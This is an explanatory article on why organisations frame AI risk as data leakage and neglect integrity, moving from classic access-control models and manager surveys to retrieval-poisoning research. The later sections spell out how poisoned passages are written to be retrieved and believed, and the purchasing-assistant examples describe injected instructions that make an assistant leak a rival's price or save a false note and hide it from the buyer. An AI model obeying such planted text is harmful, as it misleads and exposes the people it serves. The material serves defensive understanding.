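# Why organizations treat AI risk as data leakage and overlook integrity attacks

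## What do confidentiality and integrity mean for an AI system?

Information security means protecting information, and the systems that hold it, against misuse and loss. Textbooks divide this task into three properties. Confidentiality means that only those allowed to see information can see it. Integrity means that information and systems stay correct, and that only those allowed to change them can do so. Availability means that people can get the information they need in time. The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title uses the same three properties, listing integrity first and defining it as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction".

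Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* uses a payroll system to illustrate the difference. Confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary, integrity keeps employees from changing their own salaries, and availability ensures that paychecks are printed on time. A payroll office that protected only confidentiality would keep salaries secret, but some employees would eventually raise their own.

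Organizations that adopt AI have to protect all three properties. Some security specialists complain that integrity comes last. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security, describes it as an afterthought. An AI system has more parts that someone could read or alter than a payroll does, and several of them don't look like data, so judging the complaint requires some knowledge of how these systems work.

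### Models, retrieval and agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts the next piece of a huge body of text well. Further training on examples and ratings then turns it into a system that answers questions. In use, the model takes in text called the prompt, computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights don't change during use, so any information specific to the current task has to be in the prompt.

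A prompt in an office system usually combines the organization's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents needed to answer it. The model receives all of this as a single sequence. Developers train models to give the standing instructions more authority than the documents, but this is a learned tendency and sometimes fails.

Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an organization can run it on servers it controls, which is called in-house deployment.

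Weights go out of date, and they hold nothing about a company's private contracts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined the memory in a model's weights with a second memory outside it. In a typical office version the process runs as follows:

1. The organization gathers documents into a corpus, and software cuts them into passages.
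2. A component called the retriever turns each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and stores the lists in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way and picks the few passages whose numbers lie closest.
4. Software pastes those passages into the prompt beside the question, and the language model writes an answer from the whole.

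*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes text generation as a function, *y = f(x)*, that turns an input *x* into an output *y*. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds the retrieved passages, *z*, as a second input, giving *y = f(x, z)*. The user controls *x*, but anyone who can write to the corpus has some control over *z*, without needing access to the model or contact with the user. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) says RAG produces fewer invented and outdated statements because the model can refer to the retrieved material for details. This benefit depends on that material being correct.

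An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request, such as to search a database or send a message. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the process repeats until the task is finished. Many agents also keep a memory, a set of notes saved from one session and read back in the next. A wrong passage can lead an agent to take an action, whereas in a RAG system it produces a wrong answer, which a person may or may not act on.

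### A model for secrets and its mirror image

Formal models of both properties are about half a century old. The confidentiality model came from MITRE, a research contractor to the US Air Force, where Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to define "security" and "compromise" precisely. Their model has subjects, which are programs running on behalf of users, and objects, which are the things subjects use. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, counts data, stored programs, line printers and teletypewriters among the objects. Every subject and object has a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. A subject may not read an object above its own level (no reading up) or write to an object below its own level (no writing down).

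The rule on reading is intuitive. Anderson, Stajano and Lee, in *Security Policies*, call the rule on writing the model's critical innovation, and it exists because of malicious software. Suppose an outsider writes a useful text editor with a hidden function, and an official with a secret clearance runs it. The editor can now read secret files. Without the rule on writing, it could copy them into an unclassified file for the outsider to collect. The rule allows it to copy them only to places the outsider cannot read.

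Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, saw that this did not address integrity. His 1977 report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Everyone should be able to read it because many unimportant programs use it, but almost no one should be able to change it because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. No single secrecy level can meet both requirements. Biba therefore gave subjects and objects a separate integrity level and reversed the two rules for it. An object's integrity level reflects the damage that sabotaging it could do.

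| | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy levels) | Biba's strict policy (integrity levels) |
|---|---|---|
| A subject may read an object if | the subject's level is equal or higher | the subject's level is equal or lower |
| A subject may write to an object if | the subject's level is equal or lower | the subject's level is equal or higher |
| Result | secrets do not flow down | bad information does not flow up |

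The ban on reading down keeps a trusted program from reading untrusted files, which an attacker could use to sabotage it. Biba distinguished direct sabotage, in which an attacker overwrites the protected thing, from indirect sabotage, in which the attacker supplies something that the victim then uses. The report compares the two to an assault by knife and an assault by "poison covertly placed in food". A ban on writing up prevents direct sabotage, but only a limit on what a trusted program takes in prevents indirect sabotage.

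Together, the two rules prevent information from reaching an object more trusted than the one it came from. Suppose information passes from object *o₁* through subject *s₁* to object *o₂*. Since *s₁* read *o₁* and wrote to *o₂*, its integrity level can be no higher than that of *o₁* and no lower than that of *o₂*. Hence level(*o₂*) ≤ level(*s₁*) ≤ level(*o₁*), and the same step repeats along a chain of any length. According to the report, this holds only if somebody assigned the levels properly to begin with.

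A system can follow Bell and LaPadula's confidentiality rules and still violate Biba's integrity rules. For example, a company might keep its negotiated prices in a file marked secret, while the program that handles forms from its public website runs as unclassified. The program cannot read the price file, but it can write to it, because Bell and LaPadula's rules allow a program to write to a file at a higher level. If the program overwrites the file with a list that prices a €12.40 part at €14.20, the file is wrong even though no secret has leaked. Biba's rule on writing would block this change if the file had a high integrity level and the program a low one.

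Sandhu notes this weakness and a common patch for it, which lets subjects write only at their own secrecy level. The patch closes this route but doesn't protect against a careless or malicious program running at the secret level, because a secrecy label doesn't indicate trustworthiness.

The reversal is also inexact. A program must read a secret before it can leak it, but Purdue University's *Integrity* lecture notes point out that it can introduce bad information without reading anything. Restricting who can see a collection of documents therefore limits leaks but not what an outsider can add.

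Biba's strict policy prevents trusted programs from reading a great deal of useful material. Applied literally to a RAG system, it would forbid a trusted assistant to read a web page. Biba also described a looser version, the low-water mark, in which a program may read anything, but its own integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. It can then no longer write to anything above that level. Biba conceded that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of its own work by reading the wrong file. Neither version is well suited to software used mainly to read mixed sources.

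### Clark and Wilson's objection from business

Both models grew out of military work. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, objected that most discussion of computer security dealt with disclosure, while integrity is the primary concern in the data processing that businesses use to manage their operations and control their assets. A firm can survive a competitor seeing its financial records more easily than it can survive those records being wrong.

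Their alternative took its rules from bookkeeping. Certain records, called constrained data items, may change only through approved procedures, each of which must leave the books in a valid state. Separate checks confirm that the books still balance. No one person can carry out a sensitive transaction alone, and every change leaves an entry in a log that nobody can rewrite. Data from outside starts as unconstrained and becomes a trusted record only by passing through a procedure designed to admit it.

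The argument soon led four professional and government bodies to sponsor a three-day meeting in October 1987, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. Because the argument rests on commercial practice rather than a count of losses, it shows what businesses had long put effort into, but not how much harm each kind of failure does. Anderson and colleagues lend it some support, though they offer no figures either. They write that most working systems with mandatory controls on information flow use them to protect integrity, and give the example of an electricity utility whose power-dispatch and metering systems send data to the billing system but receive none back.

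### A purchasing assistant

In an imaginary but ordinary case, a manufacturer runs a purchasing assistant for its buying department. The assistant is a RAG system built on an open-weight model that the company downloaded and runs on its own servers. Staff ask it what price a contract sets for a part, which suppliers hold a given safety certificate, or whether a delivery term is normal. It answers from signed contracts, from price lists and certificates that suppliers upload through a portal, and from web pages. It keeps notes between sessions and can draft a purchase order for a buyer to approve.

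The prompt combines the contracts from the company's own legal department, the uploads from firms with an interest in the answers, and the web pages, which could come from anyone.

| Part of the assistant | What could leak | What someone could corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | past orders or emails, if the company trains the model further on them | examples that teach the model to favour one supplier |
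| Weights | traces of that company data | hidden behaviour, built in before or after the download |
| Corpus | negotiated prices, rival suppliers' terms | a false price list, an altered certificate |
| Memory | what buyers are working on | a false note that a supplier has already passed its checks |
| Prompts | staff questions, standing instructions | instructions that arrive inside a retrieved document |
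| Outputs | contract terms shown to the wrong person | an answer or draft order altered on its way to the buyer |

Security researchers have names for most of the entries in the right-hand column. Training-data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain product code in the question. An attacker who can edit the weights directly can also plant a backdoor. Retrieval poisoning means adding or altering documents in the corpus without changing the model. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content the model reads, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. A poisoned document may contain only a false price, while an injected one contains an instruction, such as to recommend a certain supplier whatever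 the question.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, contains the standard taxonomy for these terms. According to the OECD, which lists the taxonomy in its policy catalogue, it sorts attackers' goals by the property they violate: availability, integrity or privacy. The specialists' scheme therefore covers more than data leaks.

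The need for confidentiality and the need for integrity differ most for a model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so in its original form it contains none of the manufacturer's secrets, but every answer it gives depends on nobody having tampered with it. Anderson and colleagues observed the same of systems software in general, which needs extremely high integrity and very little confidentiality. A reviewer who looks only for secrets will overlook the weights, even though the rest of the system depends on them.

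### Attack, accident, and both properties at once

The assistant can give a wrong answer without being attacked. It may misread a table, a clerk may upload last year's price list, or the model may invent a certificate that no document mentions. Writers disagree about whether integrity covers such errors. Biba's report concentrated on malicious modification and left a program's internal errors to other methods. In the report, a system had integrity if it kept to its intended behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was good. Schneier and Ottenheimer, in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, use a much broader definition that includes accuracy, completeness and protection against accidental loss, so an "undo" button counts as an integrity measure.

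The wider meaning of integrity, which covers accidents as well as attacks, is useful because a buyer who overpays by €1.80 a part loses the same money either way. But counting accidents can also exaggerate the evidence about attacks. The list of integrity failures at Schneier on Security includes both the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 to a mix-up of units, and the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian hackers slipped malicious code into software that went to 18,000 customers. Only SolarWinds is evidence about attackers. Accidents also call for different defences. They aren't aimed at particular questions, so checking a sample of answers gives a fair idea of how common they are. An attacker can corrupt only the answer that benefits them, which a sample will probably miss. A buyer who sees €14.20 on the screen cannot tell from the figure alone whether it results from an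 accident or an attack. Telling them apart requires provenance, a record of where the document came from and who has changed it.

Some incidents involve both confidentiality and integrity. In 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users other people's conversation histories. Most people would call that a leak, while Schneier on Security classifies it as an integrity failure because the stored records had become mixed up, and both descriptions are accurate. Deliberate attacks can also involve both properties. For example, a supplier could upload a brochure with a hidden instruction that tells the assistant to look up a rival's contract price and request a web page whose address includes it. If the assistant complies, the price appears in the log of the supplier's web server. This breach of confidentiality began with a document that the company let in. A stolen secret can also lead to an integrity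 attack, as when a thief steals a supplier's portal password and uses it only to upload a false price list.

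## Do organizations treat AI risk mainly as data leakage?

Critics say organizations have a confidentiality framing of AI risk, meaning they treat it mainly as the risk that data leaks out of an AI system. Surveys of managers only partly support this. Managers rank leaks first when asked about the security of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but they rank inaccuracy first when it is among the answer options. None of the four large surveys discussed below, all published in 2026, offered deliberate corruption of an AI system's data as an answer, so they didn't measure how many managers worry about it.

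### Where leaks come first

The clearest evidence that organizations see AI risk as data leakage comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a yearly study produced with the consultancy Accenture and published in January. It had 804 respondents, including more than 100 chief executives. Asked which cybersecurity issues related to generative AI concerned them most, 34% chose data leaks, up from 22% a year earlier, and 29% chose the growing capabilities of attackers, down from 47%. Each year's shares add up to roughly 100%, so each person evidently gave one answer.

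| Answer option (% choosing it) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Chief executives, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks (exposure of personal data) | 21 | 22 | 34 | 30 |
| Advancing capabilities of adversaries (phishing, malware, deepfakes) | 46 | 47 | 29 | 28 |
| Technical security of the AI systems themselves | 9 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| More complex security governance | 9 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Software supply chain and code development (such as backdoors) | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
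| Legal concerns over intellectual property and liability | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Leaks were already a prominent concern before the change since 2025 that the World Economic Forum calls a "striking reversal". The option that led in 2024 and 2025 is about criminals using AI, which threatens a company whether or not it uses AI itself. The other five options mostly concern an organization's own use of AI, and leaks came first among them every year. Leaks made up 38% of the answers for those five options in 2024, 44% in 2025 and 49% in 2026.

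None of the six options mentions poisoned data, altered documents or manipulated answers. A manager worried that a supplier would plant a false price list in the purchasing assistant's corpus would probably have chosen "technical security of the AI systems themselves". One worried about a tampered model might have chosen the software supply chain, although that option appears to refer to backdoors in program code. Even if everyone who chose either option had integrity in mind, they would total 20%, compared with 34% for leaks. But people could give only one answer, so the results cannot show how many of those who chose leaks would have put corruption second.

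Elsewhere, in a box on AI agents, the study warns that attackers can manipulate them through prompt injection. But its advice on securing AI infrastructure is to protect training data "from breaches and unauthorized access", use authentication and encryption, and keep systems patched. Access controls would stop an outsider from tampering with the data, but a supplier with permission to upload documents could still upload a false one.

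Leaks also appear to lead in Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), where 73% of respondents cited what the text of the report calls "data privacy and security". Deloitte surveyed 3,235 people, from directors to top executives, in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and 3,199 of them answered this question. It asked which risks related to AI tools or applications their organization was most concerned about. The results were:

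- data privacy and/or security: 73%
- legal, intellectual property or regulatory compliance: 50%
- governance capabilities and oversight: 46%
- model quality, consistency and explainability: 46%
- workforce impact: 30%

The first option is too broad for the 73% to measure concern about leaks. Data security normally includes integrity, so someone worried only about a poisoned corpus could truthfully have chosen it. A survey by the consultancy KPMG has the same problem. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 75% of the senior leaders KPMG polled at big companies were concerned about the "cybersecurity and privacy risk" of AI tools, a category that combines the two. Both results show that executives worry about the security of AI, but not which kind of failure they have in mind.

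### Where inaccuracy comes first

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) provides the main evidence against the view that organizations treat AI risk mainly as data leakage. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026, through people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Of these organizations, 74% considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 72% considered cybersecurity one.

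Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) prints results for all 15 risks on McKinsey's list, along with the share of organizations actively working to reduce each one. It labels the figures 2025 and notes that the survey had no respondents from China. The six risks that respondents most often considered relevant were:

| Risk | Considered relevant (%) | Actively mitigated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74 | 71 |
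| Cybersecurity | 72 | 61 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63 | 53 |
| Personal or individual privacy | 54 | 44 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51 | 40 |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44 | 29 |

Privacy ranks fourth. Its share fell from 60% the year before, while the share for inaccuracy rose from 60% to 74%. The share of organizations working to reduce inaccuracy also rose, from 55% to 71%. In the World Economic Forum's results, however, concern about leaks rose by 12 points.

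The two surveys conflict less than these figures suggest, because their questions differed. The World Economic Forum asked about cybersecurity issues, so the options did not include a model simply getting things wrong. McKinsey asked about all kinds of AI risk and let people name several. It also surveyed people who work on AI governance or investment, and they are more likely than a typical executive to have seen a system fail in use.

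McKinsey's privacy figure is also a poor measure of concern about leaks. The privacy option covers personal information, but many company secrets, such as negotiated prices and unreleased designs, aren't personal. Someone worried about losing those would more naturally have chosen cybersecurity, and so would someone worried about tampering. Nearly three-quarters of organizations in the survey count inaccuracy as a risk, so leaks aren't their only concern. The survey can't show whether they worry more about leaks or about attacks on integrity, because the cybersecurity option covers both.

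A newer McKinsey survey divides cybersecurity into two options, but neither settles the question. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 which AI-related risks their organizations were working to mitigate. One cybersecurity option was AI-driven social engineering, which means using AI to trick people. The other was "AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities". As worded, both describe attackers who use AI, rather than attackers who corrupt the AI a company uses. But the accompanying text describes the second option as the exploitation of "AI-driven technical vulnerabilities", which could mean weaknesses that AI itself introduces. Respondents may have been unsure which meaning was intended.

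### Accidental error and deliberate attack

Organizations may well expect their AI systems to give wrong answers but think of those answers as accidents, which would fit all these lists. A risk register, where an organization lists its risks and its plans for each, would then record corrupted information as "inaccuracy" or "hallucination" rather than as something a supplier, a competitor or a criminal might cause on purpose.

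The survey options blur this distinction, as the purchasing assistant example shows. The table below gives the most natural option in each survey for each of two worries.

| Survey | Contract prices leak out | A supplier plants a false price list |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | data leaks | technical security of the AI systems |
| Deloitte | data privacy and/or security | the same option, or model quality |
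| McKinsey, trust survey | cybersecurity | cybersecurity or inaccuracy |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | no obvious option | inaccuracy |

Only the World Economic Forum survey has an option specifically for leaks, which refers to personal data, and no survey has one specifically for planted information. In both McKinsey surveys, a manager worried about the false price list could have chosen the same option as one worried about the model misreading a genuine list.

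Not all writing about AI risk has this gap. The Stanford HAI chapter that prints McKinsey's list begins with its own framework for responsible AI, which includes the provenance and integrity of data and robustness to "adversarial events". Neither is among the 15 risks McKinsey's respondents could choose from.

Respondents can choose only from the options a survey offers, so the surveys are weaker evidence of how respondents see AI risk than of how the people who wrote the questions see it. The surveys are also only a substitute for risk registers, which companies rarely publish. A firm that lists "inaccuracy" in its register may have a detailed plan for poisoned documents under that heading, or under "cybersecurity".

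If the register does treat corruption only as error, the firm is likely to choose the wrong defence, because the usual remedy for inaccuracy is to have people check answers. One of the good practices Tinkoff and colleagues asked about was deciding when a model's outputs need human validation "to ensure accuracy". Suppose the purchasing assistant gives 5,000 answers a month and staff check 100 of them at random. If the model misreads tables in 3% of its answers, staff have about a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. If a supplier's false price list has corrupted a single answer, they have a 2% chance of checking that answer. Even then, the checker would have to compare it with something other than the false list, and would probably blame the model for the mistake.

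### What universities tell their staff and students

Organizations' own guidelines avoid the main weakness of surveys because organizations can name any risk they like in them. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied such guidelines from 43 universities in 12 countries. Between June and December 2024, the researchers searched university websites, mainly those of the top 100 in a world ranking, for guidance on generative AI in teaching and learning. They included only documents in English, and later added guidance from the IT departments of 19 of the universities.

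Three researchers read the guidelines of 15 universities and listed their themes, which the team refined using guidelines from three more universities. Two researchers then independently labelled another 22 guidelines to test whether the themes were clear enough to apply consistently. Their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The team stopped adding universities when new documents no longer produced new themes.

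Thirty universities mentioned personal or sensitive information in their guidelines, eight mentioned malicious use, and four mentioned vulnerabilities, bugs and exploits. Ng and colleagues conclude that the guidelines describe privacy risks and misuse more fully than attacks on the technology.

Their examples of malicious use also rarely involve anyone corrupting what an AI system reads. The University of Cape Town worried about fabricated research and plagiarism, and Carnegie Mellon about more convincing phishing emails. Cornell worried that students would use jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions, to get homework answers. In each case somebody misuses a model that works as intended, or talks it out of its rules. False output does appear in the guidelines, but mostly as an accident. Northwestern, for example, warns that models can "hallucinate".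 (Where these documents mention "integrity", they usually mean academic integrity, or honest work by students and researchers.)

This pattern fits the idea that organizations expect error but not attack, though part of it comes from who the guidelines are written for. A lecturer who uses a public chatbot can control what they type into it but not its training data, so advice to lecturers is naturally about what not to type. The sample also leaves out less wealthy universities, and the guidelines date from 2024, before AI agents were common. Ng and colleagues present the work as qualitative, so the counts are a rough guide to emphasis and weak evidence about universities in general.

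IT departments are a fairer test because they choose and run systems. Of the 19 in the study, 16 simply referred staff and students to existing data protection policies. The University of Oxford warned that Microsoft's Copilot assistant might expose confidential files because "access permissions are often poorly managed". Universities' licensing agreements with AI suppliers mainly addressed the threat that suppliers would train their models on student data.

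There were exceptions. The University of Toronto's information security office warned people building their own AI systems about "adversary-provided training data", which is training-data poisoning. Imperial College London's data protection officer wanted records of software versions and of any pre-trained systems obtained from third parties. Such records are a first step towards tracking provenance, though the officer asked for them as part of a data protection assessment.

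### What security specialists list

Specialists in AI security rank integrity attacks much higher. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. Prompt injection ranks first in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. The 2025 edition ranks disclosure of sensitive information second, supply-chain weaknesses third, and poisoning of data and models fourth.

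Specialists also take leaks seriously, since disclosure was second on the 2025 list. The lists differ partly because the surveys mostly name consequences, such as a leak or a wrong answer, while several of OWASP's entries name methods of attack. Prompt injection is a method that can lead to either consequence. A manager who chose "data leaks" and a developer who put prompt injection first could be thinking of the same incident, such as the one in which the supplier's brochure gets the purchasing assistant to leak a rival's price. But they would probably look for the cause in different places, and a rule against pasting secrets into chatbots would not prevent that leak.

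The evidence supports a narrower claim than that organizations treat AI risk mainly as data leakage. Organizations do worry about wrong answers, and by McKinsey's count more of them are working on inaccuracy than on privacy. But the survey options and the university guidelines largely omit the possibility that someone might make an AI system wrong on purpose. The guidelines are better evidence that organizations overlook this risk, because the universities chose their own words, though they cover only one sector and most were for users of outside chatbots. It is plausible that companies overlook it too, but this is untested. Testing it would take a survey that offered "someone corrupts the data our AI relies on" as a separate answer from both leaks and inaccuracy, or a study of companies' risk registers.

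## How can an attacker corrupt the sources an AI system retrieves?

An attacker who can add documents to the corpus of a RAG system can often choose the system's answer to a particular question. In laboratory tests of ordinary RAG systems, one added passage produced the attacker's answer to 25% to 98% of the targeted questions, depending on the model and how the attacker wrote the passage. Defences lower these rates, some by a great deal. But most rely on poisoned passages looking unusual, on the model already knowing the true answer, or on genuine passages being in the majority, and a company cannot assume that any of these holds for its private records.

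### How a few passages outrank a large corpus

The retriever compares the vector (a list of numbers) for the question *x* with the vector for every passage *p* in the corpus *D*, and gives each passage a similarity score, sim(*x*, *p*). This score is often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The *k* passages with the highest scores form *z*, the retrieved passages in *y = f(x, z)*.

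In retrieval poisoning, the attacker adds a set of passages Γ, so the corpus becomes *D′ = D* ∪ Γ. The attack works if a poisoned passage gets into *z* and the model then bases its answer on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. To meet both, it builds each poisoned passage from two parts, *P = S ⊕ I*, where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. *S* resembles the question closely enough to get the passage retrieved, and *I* states the false answer.

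Suppose the purchasing assistant searches 400,000 passages and retrieves five for each question. A buyer asks what price a supplier's contract sets for a part. The true price is €12.40, but the supplier wants the answer to be €14.20 and uploads passages that give that price through the portal. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Retrieved from *D* | Retrieved after one poisoned upload | Retrieved after five |
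|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passage 1: €14.20 | 0.91 | – | yes | yes |
| Poisoned passages 2 to 5: €14.20 | 0.90 to 0.86 | – | – | yes |
| Contract, price clause: €12.40 | 0.82 | yes | yes | no |
| Earlier price list: €12.40 | 0.79 | yes | yes | no |
| Contract, delivery clause: no price | 0.74 | yes | yes | no |
| Data sheet for the part: no price | 0.71 | yes | yes | no |
| Contract, clause on price reviews: no figure | 0.69 | yes | no | no |
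| The other 399,995 genuine passages | 0.68 or less | no | no | no |

The poisoned passages displace the contract because similarity measures how closely a text matches the question, not whether it is true. The supplier wrote them to match this question, so they score higher than a contract written to bind two companies. The five passages make up about 0.001% of the corpus, but they are all the model reads. The size of the corpus hardly matters because a poisoned passage only has to outrank the few genuine ones on the same subject.

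### PoisonedRAG: five passages for each question

Zou and colleagues introduced this attack in 2024 and tested it on three public question sets, Natural Questions, MS-MARCO, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Each set had a corpus of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages. For each set, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and added five poisoned passages per question to the corpus. The system retrieved five passages for each question.

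An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as *S*, because no other text is more similar to it. The attacker has a language model write *I*, then checks whether a model reading only *I* gives the false answer. If it doesn't, the language model rewrites *I*, which took about two attempts on average. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. With a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times as large as the first, it succeeded on 95% of questions from Natural Questions.

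Both parts of the passage contributed. On Natural Questions, passages that only repeated the question reached the model every time but produced the false answer in just 3% of cases. Passages with only the false statement produced it in 69% of cases, although the retriever fetched only about half of them. On HotpotQA, the false statement alone succeeded every time. So an attacker may succeed with a plausible, relevant and false document, without adding text to get it retrieved.

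Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. They also checked the replies by hand and got similar results. For GPT-4, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. A more serious limitation is that the number of poisoned passages for each question equalled the number retrieved, which was five. About 96% of the passages retrieved for Natural Questions came from the attacker, so the model had almost no true information to set against the false. When the system retrieved more than five passages, it included more genuine ones and the success rate fell.

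### Attacks with a single passage

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting five passages per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. They limited the attacker to one passage per question, so the model also had genuine passages to compare it with. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 75% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, depending on the model and on whether the attacker knew the retriever.

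Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 85% to 97% of the same questions across four OpenAI models. Its passage presents the true answer as outdated and the false answer as the latest information. In the purchasing example, the passage would present €12.40 as the price before a recent amendment. This is hard for a model to dismiss because prices do change, and one of the main reasons to use RAG is to supply newer information than the model learned in training. It also gives the model a reason to discount every genuine passage. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30, the success rate barely changed.

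Other single-passage attacks persuade differently. AuthChain supports the false answer with invented experts or institutions. DenialRAG names the true answer and explains why people supposedly came to believe it by mistake. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), which introduced that attack, compares these attacks on eight models, with 100 questions from each of the three question sets. It includes only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on Natural Questions for seven of the models.

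| Answering model | PoisonedRAG, one passage (%) | AuthChain (%) | CorruptRAG (%) | DenialRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 87 | 77 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 73 | 79 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 51 | 44 | 55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 65 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 60 | 82 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 38 | 76 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 48 | 60 | 60 |

Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 resisted AuthChain and DenialRAG better than most, but CorruptRAG succeeded against it far more often than against the older GPT-4o. A company that tested its system against one of these attacks could therefore misjudge the system's vulnerability to another. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the table, is no longer the company's latest, so the figures may not hold for current models.

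The exact percentages also depend heavily on the experiment. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of at least 85% for CorruptRAG, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 44%. With 100 questions, chance could shift a result by about ten points either way, which is much too little to explain the gap. The teams chose their questions differently and wrote their own poisoned passages, and either difference could contribute. Scoring is a further problem, because Zhurekbay and colleagues also counted any reply containing the false answer as a success, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. It is safer to conclude that one poisoned passage is often enough than to rely on any particular rate.

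### How much the design of the system matters

Most of these tests used the simplest kind of RAG, which searches once and answers once. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared it with three more elaborate designs, all built on GPT-5-mini:

- In agentic RAG, the model decides what to search for and can search again before answering.
- In a debate design called MADAM-RAG, a separate copy of the model reads each retrieved passage, the copies argue, and another copy writes the final answer.
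- A recursive language model receives every passage from all the articles that seem relevant, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes small programs to search and compare them.

Korn used 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset for which a passage with the right answer was among the top ten, and added one poisoned passage for each. One version of the test used a CorruptRAG passage, and the other used an ordinary false passage with no special wording to get it retrieved or believed. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly before the attack.

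| Design | Correct answers without an attack (%) | CorruptRAG succeeded (%) | Ordinary false passage succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | 92.0 | 81.9 | 30.7 |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4 | 43.8 | 9.4 |
| Debate (MADAM-RAG) | 56.6 | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Recursive language model | 91.5 | 24.4 | 16.1 |

CorruptRAG's success rate varied by more than 57 percentage points with the same underlying model. Korn counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave the false answer and not the true one, a stricter standard than Zhurekbay and colleagues used. CorruptRAG still succeeded on 83% of all questions with simple RAG, the same rate Zhurekbay and colleagues found for GPT-5-mini, which makes the high rate for that model more credible.

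Why the recursive design did best is less clear. It may reason better about conflicting passages, or the poisoned passage may have less influence among 2,600 others than among ten. Korn could not separate the two explanations. The debate design gave no definite answer to 41% of questions even without an attack, possibly because Korn's version differed from the original. This makes it a poor test of debate in general.

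The ordinary false passage also shows what an accident might do, since an out-of-date price list contradicts the contract without an attacker. With simple RAG, the retriever fetched this passage for about 61.5% of questions, and when it did, the model adopted the false answer 52% of the time. The retriever fetched the CorruptRAG passage almost every time. CorruptRAG's advantage came partly from better retrieval and partly from how its passage was written. Among questions that simple RAG had answered correctly and for which the model received the false passage, the ordinary passage succeeded in 49% of cases and CorruptRAG's in 82%.

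Users would seldom have received a warning. According to an automated judge, simple RAG gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in only 7.5% of replies under CorruptRAG. The judge was right about only about half of such cases, so the true figure is probably nearer 4%.

### Sources that carry hidden instructions

A poisoned source can also contain a command, which makes the attack a prompt injection. A supplier's brochure might tell the purchasing assistant to save a note saying that the supplier has passed its safety checks, and not to mention the note in its reply. The buyer would see an ordinary summary of the brochure and have no reason to investigate.

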